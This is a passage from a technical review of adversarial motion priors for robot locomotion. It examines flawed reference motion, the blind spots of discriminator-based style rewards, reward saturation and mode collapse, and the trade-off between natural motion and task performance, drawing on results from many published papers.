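Retargeted motion often breaks the laws of physics. *OmniTrack* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) examined two large collections of human motion retargeted to a humanoid and found ground penetration rates of 20.3% in LAFAN1 and 67.7% in a subset of AMASS. Motion reconstructed from video can be worse. *PHUMA* (2025) reports that only 69.1 of the 231.4 hours in the video-based Humanoid-X dataset are physically feasible.

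Araújo and colleagues measured what such faults do to a policy. They retargeted 21 motions to the Unitree G1 humanoid with three methods and added a fourth version that Unitree had retargeted with its own unpublished method. They trained a separate tracking policy on each version, without tuning the rewards. For 14 of the motions, all four versions led to success rates above 98%. Success on the other seven depended on the retargeting, and the worst failures had visible causes.

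| Motion and fault | Success in the training simulator | Success in a second simulator | Success in both with Unitree's retargeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance, body up to 60 cm below the floor | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |
| Stop-and-go run, legs passing through each other | 20% | 26% | 100% |
| Another dance, sudden jumps at the waist | 96% | 51% | 100% |

The waist jumps matter most for premise 1 because the policy that produced them was not robust, even though it stayed close to its reference. It tracked the reference closely enough to succeed almost every time in the training simulator, but failed in about half the trials when the simulator changed. The second test also added delays and errors in estimating the robot's state, so the change in physics may not fully explain the failures.

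Araújo and colleagues suspect that enough reward engineering and domain randomization can hide most retargeting faults. If so, some hand-designed terms compensate for bad reference motion, and an engineer who removes them will need cleaner data.

Cleaning the data also takes design work. *LIMMT* (2026) rejects any clip whose joints move impossibly fast, then scores the rest by subtracting six weighted penalties, including one for floating, from 100. It keeps only clips that score at least 90. These penalties resemble hand-designed reward terms, but they apply to the dataset instead of the policy. Cleaning may still save effort, because an engineer can reuse the cleaned clips for many policies.

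Li, Zhi and colleagues repair faulty clips instead of discarding them. They first train a policy that has access to everything in the simulator, have it follow the faulty clips, and record the simulated robot's motion. The recordings contain no penetration or floating and become the reference motion for the final policy. *ReActor* (2026) also retargets motion inside a physics simulation.

For premise 1, this repair is circular. The new reference motion is feasible according to the simulator, and the team recorded it without domain randomization. If the simulated floor has too much friction, the repaired clip can depend on that friction, and so will a policy that stays close to the clip. The team did limit the motors to the real robot's torque, and a real G1 later performed the LAFAN1 motions, including cartwheels and flips. But the team trained the final policy with extensive randomization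 and smoothness penalties, so its success doesn't show that the repaired clips were sound by themselves.

### How much bad data a discriminator can absorb

These studies mostly concern tracking, where the robot has to match a particular frame even if the frame is impossible. Style rewards should be less sensitive to impossible frames. The AMP paper reports that the discriminator gave a useful reward for a wide range of movements, even though some recorded transitions may have been impossible for the character. Wen and colleagues say that adversarial training helps policies generalize from partial or imperfect demonstrations.

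The ideal discriminator shows why. Suppose the robot can't perform a fraction $q$ of the reference transitions and reproduces all the others in their original proportions. Each step then earns a style reward of

$$1 - \frac{1}{(2-q)^2}$$

A policy that follows only the possible parts of the reference motion earns a reward of 0.75 when no transitions are impossible, 0.69 when a fifth are, and 0.44 when two thirds are. The robot loses some reward but never has to attempt the impossible frames. However, in the last case a policy that abandons the reference motion gives up only 0.44 instead of 0.75, so bad data also reduces the reward lost by exploiting the simulator.

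The discriminator cannot detect some faults in the reference motion. AMP's features include foot positions relative to the pelvis but not the pelvis's height above the floor, so a clip that floats 5 cm too high looks the same as a correct one. Foot sliding does appear in the features, as a mismatch between leg movement and body speed. If the simulator lets the robot slide in the same way, the policy earns style reward for copying the fault.

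The evidence for this tolerance is also limited. The AMP paper used simulated characters, so it could not show whether policies trained on faulty clips work on hardware. Wen and colleagues mainly tested clips that didn't suit the task, such as flat-ground walking for a humanoid on stairs. They observed that when the clips fit the task badly, the discriminator can tell the policy's motion from the clips too easily, and its feedback becomes less informative. The policy then repeated one fragment of the gait cycle instead of learning the whole stride. To counter this, they also scored a mirror image of every transition, which restored a more symmetrical walk.

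## What the learned reward cannot see and how it is fooled

The inputs to AMP's discriminator omit pelvis height, torques, contact forces and everything that happens between two control steps. Premise 2 requires that exploitation leave a trace in those inputs and that the discriminator give that trace a low score, and either condition can fail.

### Same motion, different forces

A legged robot's motion obeys

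$$M(q)\,\ddot q + h(q,\dot q) = S^\top\tau + \sum_i J_i(q)^\top f_i$$

where $q$ holds the position of the body and the joints, $M$ is the mass matrix, and $h$ collects gravity and the effects of velocity. On the right are the motor torques $\tau$ and the contact force $f_i$ at each foot, with $S$ and $J_i$ mapping them onto the body and joints. AMP's inputs are positions and velocities, and two successive velocities give a rough acceleration. So a discriminator can learn about the left-hand side, but of the right-hand side it can learn only the sum.

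When several feet are on the ground, many combinations of joint torque and contact force produce the same motion. For example, a 12 kg robot dog standing still, with about 29 newtons of weight on each foot, can stand relaxed or press its left and right feet outwards against the floor with 20 newtons each. The sideways forces cancel, so the pose and the style reward are the same in both cases. A simulated floor with a friction coefficient of 1 allows the outward pressing, but on a real floor with a coefficient of 0.4 the feet slip at about 12 newtons. Randomizing the friction in simulation would discourage this stance.

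The motion determines the torques when only one foot is on the ground, but the discriminator has no information about what the motors can deliver or how long they take to respond. It could therefore give a high style reward to a walk like the one ANYmal learned without a motor model.

Timing causes another gap. Peng and colleagues ran AMP's simulator at 1,200 steps per second and the policy at 30, so 40 physics steps pass between the two states of a transition. A foot can hit the floor hard and rebound within that time, leaving only a change in velocity as evidence. Fast vibration can also pass for slow movement. If a joint shakes 28 times a second and we sample it 30 times a second, the sampled positions trace an ordinary 2 Hz swing. The joint's velocity gives the shaking away, because it is 14 times higher than in a real 2 Hz swing of the same size. (The policy changes its targets too slowly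 to command such a vibration directly. It would have to come from the joint controllers or from feet chattering on the ground.)

### Choosing the inputs is design work

The engineer decides whether to include velocities, and AMP's tests show that omitting them can cause the character to fail at its task. When Peng and colleagues removed the velocity features, a character that was supposed to roll along the ground held a fixed pose instead. They had expected two consecutive poses to contain enough information about speed. But if the two-second clip contains one full turn, the body rotates only about 6 degrees per control step, so a frozen pose differs little from a real transition. Expressed as velocity, the same difference is 0 versus about 180 degrees per second.

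The frozen pose was physically sound, so the failure lay in the reward and not the simulator. The same is true of the front flip, which failed even with the velocity features in place. The character shuffled forwards to avoid falling, and its pose error averaged 0.425 m, compared with 0.278 m for a tracking reward. The policy may have got stuck because its return would have had to drop before it could improve. For example, with illustrative per-step rewards and the experiments' discount factor of 0.95, a shuffle that earns 0.25 per step indefinitely has a discounted return of 5, while an attempted flip that earns 0.5 per step but ends in a fall after ten steps has a return of only about 4.

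The gradient penalty keeps the discriminator's scores flat around the recorded transitions. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training and the final motion had visible artifacts.

An engineer who adopts AMP makes choices like these instead of writing penalties. This is probably less work, since Peng and colleagues used one set of features for a humanoid, a dog and a Tyrannosaurus. But nothing alerts the engineer to a missing feature, whereas a missing torque penalty is easy to spot in a list of reward terms.

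### When the score stops guiding the policy

A discriminator can have all the inputs it needs and still give a useless reward, for example when its output saturates. Ho and Ermon's discriminator passes a raw score $u$ through a sigmoid function, $D = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, so their reward is $\log(1+e^u)$. If a clumsy movement has $u=-10$ and a slightly better one has $u=-8$, the rewards are 0.00005 and 0.0003. Both are effectively zero beside a task reward of around 1.

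AMP's squared loss avoids this flattening. If the discriminator's output rises from −1 to −0.9, the style reward rises from 0 to about 0.1. But the reward is still flat if the discriminator separates the policy's motion from the reference motion so well that everything the policy does scores −1. The task reward alone then guides training, as it did when the A1 learned to vibrate.

The other common failure is mode collapse, in which the policy imitates a few of the recorded behaviours and ignores the rest. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that AMP is susceptible to it when the dataset is large and varied. An ideal discriminator would discourage collapse. If the clips contain $n$ equally common gaits that share no transitions, and the policy uses only one, each step earns

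$$1 - \left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^2$$

which is 0.75 for one gait, 0.56 for two and 0.31 for five. A step of a neglected gait would earn close to 1. The trouble is getting there. A trotting robot that makes small random changes to its actions doesn't start to canter. It stumbles, and the stumble resembles nothing in the clips. Each gait is a local optimum with a region of low reward around it.

A policy that collapses onto one recorded gait is still copying the reference, so the collapse is not exploitation. But it reduces the penalty for exploitation, because the policy has less style reward to lose.

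Researchers still consider mode collapse unsolved. *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) gives it as a reason to avoid adversarial training. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related bias, in which a single prior for all situations pulls the policy towards the most common motion in the data. If the dataset is mostly walking, the policy will favour walking even when the target is far away and running would be better. The paper's method learns which motions suit which situations from the steps that turned out better than expected, then gives those clips more weight in training. It raised AMP's task return on all five simulated tasks tested. The method reweights clips but adds no information about forces, so it doesn't make simulator exploitation easier to detect.

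### A discriminator that ranked correctly and still failed

A discriminator can also rank behaviour correctly and still produce a poor policy. This happened when Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, used Ho and Ermon's method to train a policy for a robotic version of Klask. In this table game, each player moves a peg with a magnet under the board and tries to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. When they changed only the distance between peg and ball, the discriminator's score always rose as the peg got closer. That preference is sensible, because the hand-designed reward for their expert player also encouraged staying near the ball.

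The policy nevertheless drifted passively towards the centre of the board. In games against a copy of itself it scored 0.116 goals per episode, and in about 20% of episodes a peg ended up in a goal, which counts as a fault. The discriminator's output had ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52 over all distances. Under Ho and Ermon's reward, the best and worst positions therefore differ by about 0.05 per step.

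Sohm and colleagues do not blame the narrow range alone. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 m/s, while the learner could command up to 1 m/s and exceeded 0.2 m/s on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator may have relied on the size of the commands and made little use of positions. Yet its accuracy was only 55–60%, although command size should have separated almost every sample. This may be because the researchers, to stabilize training, froze the discriminator whenever it became too good at recognizing the learner's samples.

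The game has limited bearing on walking because it has an opponent and no gait, and because the discriminator received single moments with their actions rather than transitions between poses. The excessive commands are more relevant. The team had fitted its motor model to commands of up to 0.2 m/s, so the policy spent nearly all its time outside the range in which anyone had checked the simulator. A hard limit in the robotic fish's controller kept it within its checked range. Here the discriminator received the commands as an input, but the learned reward still did not keep them in range. The team never ran the policy on the physical table, so it is unknown whether the policy gained anything from simulator errors.

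### Adding momentum and contact forces

*ADP*, short for adversarial dynamics priors, supplies missing inputs to the discriminator. It keeps AMP's squared loss and the shape of its reward, but replaces the joint angles and velocities with the velocity of the centre of mass, the body's angular momentum and its rate of change, the force on each foot, and whether each foot is touching the ground. The discriminator receives eight successive time steps of these, along with the commanded velocity and the error in following it.

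Motion capture doesn't contain foot forces, so the researchers computed their reference data. They modelled the robot as a single rigid body and searched for foot forces that would carry it at a commanded speed, with limits on total force and friction. The reference is therefore consistent with simplified physics, but no animal or human performed it.

One experiment tested four policies trained to control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Under each policy, the robot was pushed in four directions, and each push instantly changed its velocity by 3 m/s.

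| Training reward | Recovered without falling | Recovery time (s) | Velocity error after the push (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 5.5% | 10.52 | 2.89 |
| Direct reward for matching the dynamics | 14.1% | 9.73 | 2.68 |
| AMP | 73.4% | 4.76 | 1.30 |
| ADP | 91.4% | 2.48 | 0.84 |

Falls receive fixed penalties in the last two columns, so all three columns partly measure the same thing. The direct reward used the same features and reference data as ADP but scored the distance to the average of each type of motion. Its poor result suggests the features are not enough without the discriminator.

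The paper also reports the hardest push that each policy survived at least 80% of the time, and ADP's is 16.7% higher than AMP's. That difference is a single step in the series of pushes tested. AMP's threshold also corresponds to a 3 m/s push, but the table shows AMP recovering from that push only 73.4% of the time, so the two results are inconsistent.

The comparison with AMP may not isolate the effect of dynamics features either. Both methods used the same source trajectories, but the paper lists AMP's inputs as joint poses, joint velocities, and hand and foot positions, without the pelvis velocities that the original method includes. A shove changes the body's velocity before it changes the joints. Some of ADP's advantage could therefore come from body velocity, or from receiving the command and the tracking error, rather than from forces and momentum.

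Removing individual inputs gives better evidence. Without the foot forces, the success rate fell from 91.4% to 82.0%. Without angular momentum it fell to 45.3%, and without the signal for foot contact to 30.5%. The number of time steps mattered just as much:

| Time steps given to the discriminator | Recovered without falling |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1% |
| 4 | 49.2% |
| 8 | 91.4% |
| 16 | 33.6% |

Most of these variants did worse than plain AMP. ADP with well-chosen inputs handles pushes very well, but finding those inputs took the kind of trial and error that learned rewards are supposed to reduce. The total reward still contains regularization terms.

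With ADP, the discriminator can now detect a foot that pushes sideways much harder than the reference, so the outward-pressing stance should lose reward. But the discriminator no longer receives joint angles and velocities, and the researchers acknowledge that nothing in the prior enforces natural joint motion. It still doesn't receive motor torque either. The foot forces also come from the simulator's contact model. If that model is wrong, the policy can match the reference forces in simulation and produce different ones on a real floor.

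The experiments measured recovery from pushes but did not test whether a policy keeps its score when the simulator is corrected. The researchers also pushed a real G1 by hand and filmed ADP and AMP side by side, which they present as a qualitative check of transfer.

### A reward that stays fixed

AMP's discriminator keeps learning for as long as the policy does. In *SMP*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a discriminator that had stopped learning. They trained it together with a policy, froze it, and used it as the reward for a new policy on the same task. A simulated humanoid had to reach a target in one of 12 styles, such as walking like a zombie or with its arms spread like an aeroplane. A separate classifier judged whether the style was right.

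| Style reward | Task return (maximum 1) | Correct style |
|---|---|---|
| AMP, discriminator still learning | 0.874 | 96.2% |
| AMP, frozen discriminator | 0.771 | 20.5% |
| Score-matching prior, frozen | 0.879 | 96.2% |

The clearest case of a policy fooling a style reward is the aeroplane policy trained with the frozen discriminator. It reached its targets as well as ordinary AMP did, but the classifier never recognized the style. The discriminator became less accurate as training went on, which Mu and colleagues take as a sign that the policies were exploiting its errors.

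It also explains why AMP resists exploitation. A discriminator learns only to separate the clips from the movements one policy has made so far. Its scores for other movements are close to arbitrary, and some are too high. In normal training, a policy that finds an overrated movement soon produces many examples of it, and the next updates lower the score. AMP depends on this constant correction, so a discriminator saved at the end of training can't serve as a general test of natural movement.

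The score-matching prior in the last row uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. Mu and colleagues train it once on recorded motion and then freeze it. To score the policy, they take its latest ten frames, add random noise $\epsilon$, and have the network predict that noise. The prediction $\hat\epsilon$ is accurate only if the underlying motion resembles the training data, so the reward is

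$$r^{s} = \exp\left(-\frac{w}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\|\hat\epsilon_i - \epsilon_i\|^2\right)$$

averaged over three noise levels, with a weight $w$. Noise is what keeps the score informative far from the clips. A clumsy movement is unlike anything in the data, but under enough noise it becomes similar to noisy versions of real motion, which the network has seen in training. Too much noise would hide the details, so the lowest level serves to catch small faults such as jitter.

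Training a policy amounts to a long search for errors in the reward. In these tests, policies exploited such errors in the frozen discriminator but not in the frozen diffusion model, which removes one way to cheat. The approach also worked for getting up after a fall, a task where policies often resort to violent movements. With only the prior and a task reward for raising the body, the simulated humanoid got up in 99.8% of trials.

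The method adds no information about forces. Its inputs are the pelvis velocities, joint rotations, and hand and foot positions. It leaves out joint velocities, which AMP includes, and relies on the ten frames instead. A policy that exploits a bad friction or motor model while moving through ordinary poses should score just as well as before. Mu and colleagues deployed policies on a real G1, which walked under steering commands, recovered its balance and performed a spinning kick. The policies evidently transferred, but the runs do not show how much the prior contributed.

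### A reward that grows with distance

A more direct remedy for saturation is to measure how far the policy's motion is from the reference. The Jensen–Shannon divergence behind Ho and Ermon's method is at its maximum whenever two distributions don't overlap, however far apart they are. Optimal transport instead pairs samples from the two distributions so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. This total keeps falling as the policy's motion gets closer to the reference.

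*Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the simplest version of this idea fails. That version pairs each of the policy's movements with several recorded ones and rewards the policy for approaching their average. Recorded steps from different parts of the stride cancel out when averaged. The averaged targets kept a forward speed of about 0.84 m/s but lost roughly 90% of the leg velocity, so the policy was rewarded for gliding forward with little leg movement, and it learned to stand still.

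Their own method trains a network to score motion directly. After each batch of simulation, they pair ten-frame histories from the policy with histories from the recording. The network learns from the policy's motion and from points on the straight lines between paired samples, so it has some basis for scoring movements better than anything the policy has yet done.

The test used a simulated G1, one seven-second walking clip, 50 million training steps and no task reward. Some policies started each episode from a pose in the clip. Others started from a fixed standing pose, so their first attempts were far from the reference.

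| Start | Reward | Forward speed (m/s) | Falls in 1,024 episodes | Leg movement relative to the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose from the clip | AMP | 0.478 | 3 | 1.04 |
| Pose from the clip | Flow-matched | 0.727 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Fixed pose | AMP | 0.000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Fixed pose | Flow-matched, without the in-between points | 0.147 | 243 | 0.70 |
| Fixed pose | Flow-matched | 0.338 | 129 | 0.75 |

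Starting from the fixed pose, AMP's policy stood still for the full ten seconds of every episode, so an evaluation that counted only falls would have ranked it first. This result fits the account of saturation above, especially as this version of AMP used a logistic loss instead of the original squared loss. But Zou and colleagues do not claim that saturation alone explains it. Training also lasted only fifty million steps, half the minimum in the original AMP experiments, so AMP might have started walking with more training.

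The flow-matched reward mainly makes training more reliable. It helped the policy escape from standing still, but its inputs are again poses and velocities, so it does not measure torques or foot forces. The evidence is thin, with one training seed, one clip and no hardware test. An even simpler version drops both the in-between points and the training on the slope of the score. When started from poses in the clip, it walked at 0.776 m/s, slightly faster than the full version.

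The scaling of the learned reward could weaken its protection against exploitation. After each batch, Zou and colleagues rescale the scores so that the median movement earns a reward of 1. This keeps the signal strong early in training, when every movement is poor. But if a task reward gradually drew the whole batch away from the reference clip, the median movement would still earn a style reward of 1. The policy would then no longer lose a fixed amount of reward per step for abandoning the reference, as the earlier comparison assumed.

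## Naturalness against task performance

According to premise 3, an agent can stay close to the reference motion and still do its task. Testing this requires measuring both task performance and closeness. Task performance is fairly easy to score, but papers that report "more natural" motion often measure different things.

### What "natural" measures

The discriminator's score is the most convenient measure of naturalness because training already produces it. But its scale shifts as the discriminator learns, so researchers also need a measure from outside the training loop. Pose error compares the robot's joint positions with those in the reference clip, though the two measures can give different results even for a perfect imitation.

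If a robot copies a recorded walk exactly but half a stride late, every transition still appears in the clip, so an ideal discriminator gives it a reward of 0.75, the same as for perfect imitation. But if each foot swings from 0.3 m behind the hip to 0.3 m ahead of it, the feet are up to 0.6 m out of place in a frame-by-frame comparison. Peng and colleagues therefore aligned the two motions in time before measuring pose error.

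Pose error can also miss a fault. A 1 cm tremor adds at most about a centimetre to the pose error, even if the motors work far harder. Cost of transport would increase with the tremor, but efficient motion need not look natural. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the simulated Husky used less energy when trained with hand-designed reward terms than when trained to imitate a dog.

Human ratings are the most direct test of whether movement looks natural. Peng and colleagues measure pose error in a way that, they note, earlier studies found to match human judgments of similarity, but they report no ratings of their own characters. Viewers would also miss problems that don't show on video, such as a walk that looks ordinary but that no real motors could produce.

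In *T-GMP*, the method for humanoids on varied terrain, different versions scored best on two of the motion measures. The maximum mean discrepancy measures the distance between the robot's motion and the human recordings, and the full method had the lowest distance on every terrain. The silhouette score is high when the robot moves consistently on each terrain and differently on different ones. A variant trained on reference motion that often didn't match the terrain had the best silhouette score, 0.168, compared with 0.127 for the full method and 0.095 for plain AMP. That variant's movements were incoherent mixtures of styles, and the paper calls its score anomalous.

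### What the clips have to cover

The original AMP experiments provide the clearest test of premise 3. A simulated humanoid had to follow a commanded direction and speed, with its return scaled from 0 to 1. Peng and colleagues changed only the reference motion, except that they also fixed the speed at 1 m/s for the two slow styles.

| Reference motion | Length (s) | Commanded speed (m/s) | Task return |
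|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, jogging and running | 434.1 | 1–5 | 0.90 |
| Running only | 204.4 | 1–5 | 0.63 |
| Walking only | 229.6 | 1–5 | 0.46 |
| Stealthy walk | 136.5 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Zombie walk | 18.3 | 1 | 0.94 |

The lengths and clip counts suggest that the mixed dataset is the walking and running sets combined. If so, the walking-only agents had more than half of the mixed data and got about half the return. They never broke into a run, so they could not reach the higher speeds. The running-only agents could not match the lower speeds. With the mixed data, the humanoid walked at about 1 m/s, jogged at 2.5 m/s and ran at 4.5 m/s.

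The reward weights may not fully explain why the walkers never ran. With AMP's equal weights, as calculated earlier, abandoning the clips increases the total reward if it raises the task reward by more than 0.75. If walking earns almost no task reward when the command is 5 m/s, running in any style should have increased the total. The walkers were probably stuck in a local optimum, like the trotting robot that stumbles before it can canter. Every episode also began from a walking pose. Running clips remove both obstacles, because running then earns style reward and some episodes begin mid-run.

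A style can also reduce performance when the speed is not fixed. On a target-reaching task, the return was 0.63 with the mixed data and 0.50 with the zombie walk. On a ball-dribbling task, it was 0.78 with the mixed data and 0.60 with the zombie walk.

Agents can learn some movements that their clips don't show. After Peng and colleagues added clips of getting up from the ground, a humanoid that fell forwards tucked into a roll, which no clip showed, and got back on its feet sooner. Another humanoid learned to walk up to a target and punch it, though each of its clips showed only walking or only punching. In both cases the new behaviour joins or adapts recorded movements and also helps with the task. Walking clips could not be joined or adapted in this way to produce a run.

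Peng and colleagues also trained policies without motion data. AMP performed about as well as these policies on the tasks compared, and its motion looked far more lifelike. So premise 3 can hold, at least in simulation and with clips that suit the task.

### The style weight as an exchange rate

When the clips and the task disagree, the weights set the exchange rate between task reward gained and style reward lost. Suppose all the clips show speed $v_0$, the command is $v^*$, and near those speeds each reward falls with the square of the error, with steepness $b$ for the task and $a$ for style. The best speed is then a weighted average:

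$$v = \frac{w^g b\,v^* + w^s a\,v_0}{w^g b + w^s a}$$

When the reference clips move at 1 m/s, the commanded speed is 2 m/s, and the style and task rewards have equal weight and steepness, the robot settles at 1.5 m/s. Doubling the style weight slows it to 1.33 m/s. The robot dog's speed shortfall of 4 to 10% may be a mild case of this compromise between matching the clips and following the command.

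Lowering the style weight brings the speed closer to the command, but it also weakens the penalty for every other departure from the reference motion, including tremors and exploitation of the simulator, because the same weight applies to a useful longer stride and a harmful vibration. Adding clips at 2 m/s works better because the style reward then no longer penalizes moving at the commanded speed.

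One alternative is to leave part of the body out of the style reward. *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators* (2026) removes the arm joints and hands from the discriminator's inputs, so the robot can push a cart while its legs keep their walking style. The style weight can then be high (1.75, against 1.0 for the task), but the style reward no longer discourages strange arm movements.

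*Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a separate discriminator for each skill because, with a single AMP discriminator, the policy may pick the easier style or blend styles when several suit the same task. The paper's four-legged robot can also stand up and move around on two legs. It learned those two skills from an ordinary task reward, so a robot can combine skills that have reference motion with skills that don't.

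*Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) uses one discriminator for getting up and another for walking and running. The robot's state determines which one supplies the reward, but someone still has to sort the reference clips by skill. The walking and running discriminator also receives the speed command, so the same running step can score well at a high commanded speed and badly at a low one. AMP's original discriminator could not make that distinction because it did not receive the command.

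The weights can also change. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) reduces its tracking rewards when the reference pose puts the centre of mass too far horizontally from the point where the ground supports the body, which gives the robot more freedom to balance. Wen and colleagues' method keeps the task return above a threshold and uses a multiplier to shift training towards style once the policy meets that threshold.

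*DAMP* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes "dynamic reward interpolation" for a humanoid that crosses obstacles without cameras. The printed formula is an ordinary weighted sum, with no schedule and no values for the two weights, and the method was not compared with fixed weights. The experiments are therefore evidence about the style reward, covered below, but not about changing its weight.

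### Reference motion that depends on the terrain

T-GMP's standard for good style varies with the terrain. Its researchers recorded people crossing obstacles in a motion-capture studio and retargeted the motion to Kuavo, a 1.66 m humanoid. For each terrain, they used AMP to train an expert policy in simulation, with access to information that the real robot lacks. They then recorded 29.6 minutes of the experts' motion over eight terrains, with a ground-height map for every frame.

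A generative network then learned to turn a height map and a random input into a 16-frame sequence of robot motion. While the final policy trains, this network supplies reference motion for the ground in front of the robot, and the discriminator also receives the height map. The robot can therefore earn full style reward for lowering its body on stairs without adopting that posture as its normal walk on flat ground.

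These are some of the success rates in simulation, in percent. The last column is the average over all seven obstacle terrains.

| Method | Beam | 0.3 m stage | Stairs down | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style reward | 79.7 | 93.4 | 85.6 | 89.3 |
| AMP | 86.7 | 90.3 | 82.6 | 90.2 |
| T-GMP | 96.9 | 96.1 | 93.8 | 97.4 |
| T-GMP, discriminator without terrain | 81.4 | 89.1 | 82.4 | 91.7 |
| T-GMP without foothold penalty | 94.1 | 95.7 | 85.9 | 95.4 |

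Plain AMP did about 3 points worse than no style reward on the stage and the descending stairs, although its data included both. The paper doesn't report the spread between training runs, so a 3-point gap is weak evidence that naturalness conflicts with task performance. Removing terrain from the discriminator's inputs lowered performance more, by 11 points on the descending stairs and 15 on the beam. Including the right clips in the dataset is evidently not enough if the discriminator can't match them to the right terrain.

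Some of the improvement came from hand-designed additions. The foothold penalty, which discourages stubbed toes and half-supported feet, added 8 points on the descending stairs. For difficult terrains, the researchers also trained the experts with extra constraints on body height and on how the arms are used for balance. Kuavo therefore spreads its arms on a beam partly because of an engineer's idea of human balance. The final reference motion also comes from simulated experts, which creates the same circularity as repairing clips in a simulator.

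Adding a new terrain requires new recordings, about 12 hours to train an expert, and 3 hours to train the generator. The real Kuavo crossed all eight terrains, but the paper does not give the number of successful and failed attempts.

### Reference motion that depends on the task

Mo and colleagues reweight the clips to suit the situation, and nobody has to label them. Two networks turn the current task context $c$, such as the direction and distance of a target, and a motion $x$ into codes. Their similarity $R(c,x)$ sets the weight of each clip:

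$$w(c,x) = \frac{e^{\alpha R(c,x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[e^{\alpha R(c,x')}\right]}$$

The average runs over the reference motion, and $\alpha$ sets how selective the weights are. If a dataset has two equally common clips with similarities of 0.5 and −0.5, and $\alpha = 2$, the weights are 1.76 and 0.24, so the better match counts about seven times as much as the other.

When a movement turns out better than expected, training moves its code closer to the context's code. Another training term keeps the contexts close to recorded motion, so that the policy's clumsy early movements don't become the standard. The AMP discriminator trains as usual, and a small added network adjusts its score according to the context.

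In the target-reaching task, walking clips had high weights everywhere early in training. By the end, the weights favoured walking clips when the target was nearby and ahead, and fast running clips when it was distant. Mo and colleagues tested the idea on AMP and on the score-matching prior, the frozen diffusion model described earlier. The table shows average task returns over three training runs.

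| Task | AMP | AMP with context | Score-matching prior | Score-matching prior with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 408 | 467 | 376 | 437 |
| Steering | 299 | 480 | 496 | 512 |
| Follow a path | 184 | 302 | 252 | 268 |
| Dodge a ball | 424 | 458 | 447 | 471 |
| Dribble a ball | 319 | 456 | 458 | 466 |

All the methods used the locomotion clips from the AMP paper, so AMP's low returns on some tasks were not due to missing data. The score-matching prior did much better than AMP at steering and dribbling, even without context, which suggests that part of the problem is specific to AMP.

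The context method is also less affected by imbalanced data. When Mo and colleagues repeated every walking clip 100 times, AMP's return on the target-reaching task fell by 11.5%, compared with 2.8% for the version with context.

Better clip selection doesn't explain all of the gain. On dribbling, giving the discriminator the context beat AMP even when all clips had equal weights. Randomly shuffled weights also did well eventually, but training took longer. On ball-dodging, equal weights helped little and shuffled weights gave erratic results.

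Mo and colleagues did not measure motion quality, which limits what their experiment can show about premise 3. A policy might earn more task reward because it selects better clips, or because the adjusted discriminator lets it deviate further from all the clips. Their method also can't supply a movement that isn't in the clips.

### Rough terrain and sideways walking

In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue that AMP with limited reference data often fails to generalize to rough terrain or to produce stable sideways movement. They give this as a reason for using hand-designed gait rewards on TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid. But their experiments don't test the claim, because they compare ways of preparing a policy for the gap between simulation and reality and include no AMP policy.

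Kang and colleagues provide some direct evidence that a learned style reward can hurt task performance. They trained a quadruped to cross obstacles, using reference clips of flat-ground motion and adding AMP's style reward to a full set of task, regularization and hand-designed style terms. Over repeated attempts, the policies followed commands poorly, stayed too close to the reference motion or lost a coherent gait. The discriminator gave its best scores to flat-ground steps, but the obstacles required higher steps. The researchers kept the reward coefficients from their other experiments, so a lower style weight might have worked better.

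*Hiking in the Wild* (Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general failure. The paper trained a Unitree G1 humanoid with a depth camera to walk over stairs, gaps and boxes. In simulation, it compared the full method with a version without a style reward.

| Terrain | Success with style reward | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | 100% | 0% |
| Platform up | 100% | 0% |
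| Small boxes | 99.1% | 0% |
| Large box | 100% | 13.8% |
| Stairs down | 99.95% | 98.4% |
| Gap | 100% | 99.9% |

The style reward improved task performance wherever the robot had to lift its legs high, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. This is largely because the 380 seconds of walking data included people climbing stairs and platforms, so the style reward encouraged the movement the task needed.

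The style reward was also a very small part of the total reward. With a weight of 0.25, perfect imitation earns 0.19 per step, against up to 7 for following commands and staying upright. A reward that small can hardly keep a policy close to the clips when the task favors different motion. It more likely helped the policy discover high steps that it would not have found by chance. The style reward may also seem more important than it is, because the researchers presumably tuned the other reward terms with it in place, and several of those terms penalize unusual postures.

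With both the style reward and a penalty for stepping on edges, the policies climbed and descended stairs on the real G1 in all 10 trials in each direction. Without the penalty, the robot succeeded in 8 of 10 trials going up and 6 of 10 going down, although success in simulation stayed above 99.8% in both directions.

Shen and colleagues found a smaller benefit on their humanoid. Training moves a robot to harder terrain when it does well. With the style reward, the average level reached was 5.76 on stairs and 5.89 on rough ground, compared with 4.74 and 4.32 without it. In real trials, the policy without the style reward lifted its legs too high and knocked its ankles on the hardest terrain. Another method that used AMP reached only 4.54 on stairs. Removing the part of DAMP that estimates the robot's state lowered the level to 3.38, so the style reward did not make up for the loss of state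 estimation.

None of these results settles the question of sideways walking. Zhu and colleagues always set the sideways command to zero, Shen and colleagues list ranges only for forward speed and turning, and T-GMP's flat-ground clips show walking forwards, backwards and turning. The nearest test is the steering task used by Mo and colleagues, where the humanoid must move in one direction while facing another. AMP's return was 38% lower than that of the version with context. This fits the claim that AMP handles such movement poorly, but not the explanation that limited data is the cause, because both versions used the same clips. The return also measures the whole task, not just sideways steps.

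### When a few seconds are enough

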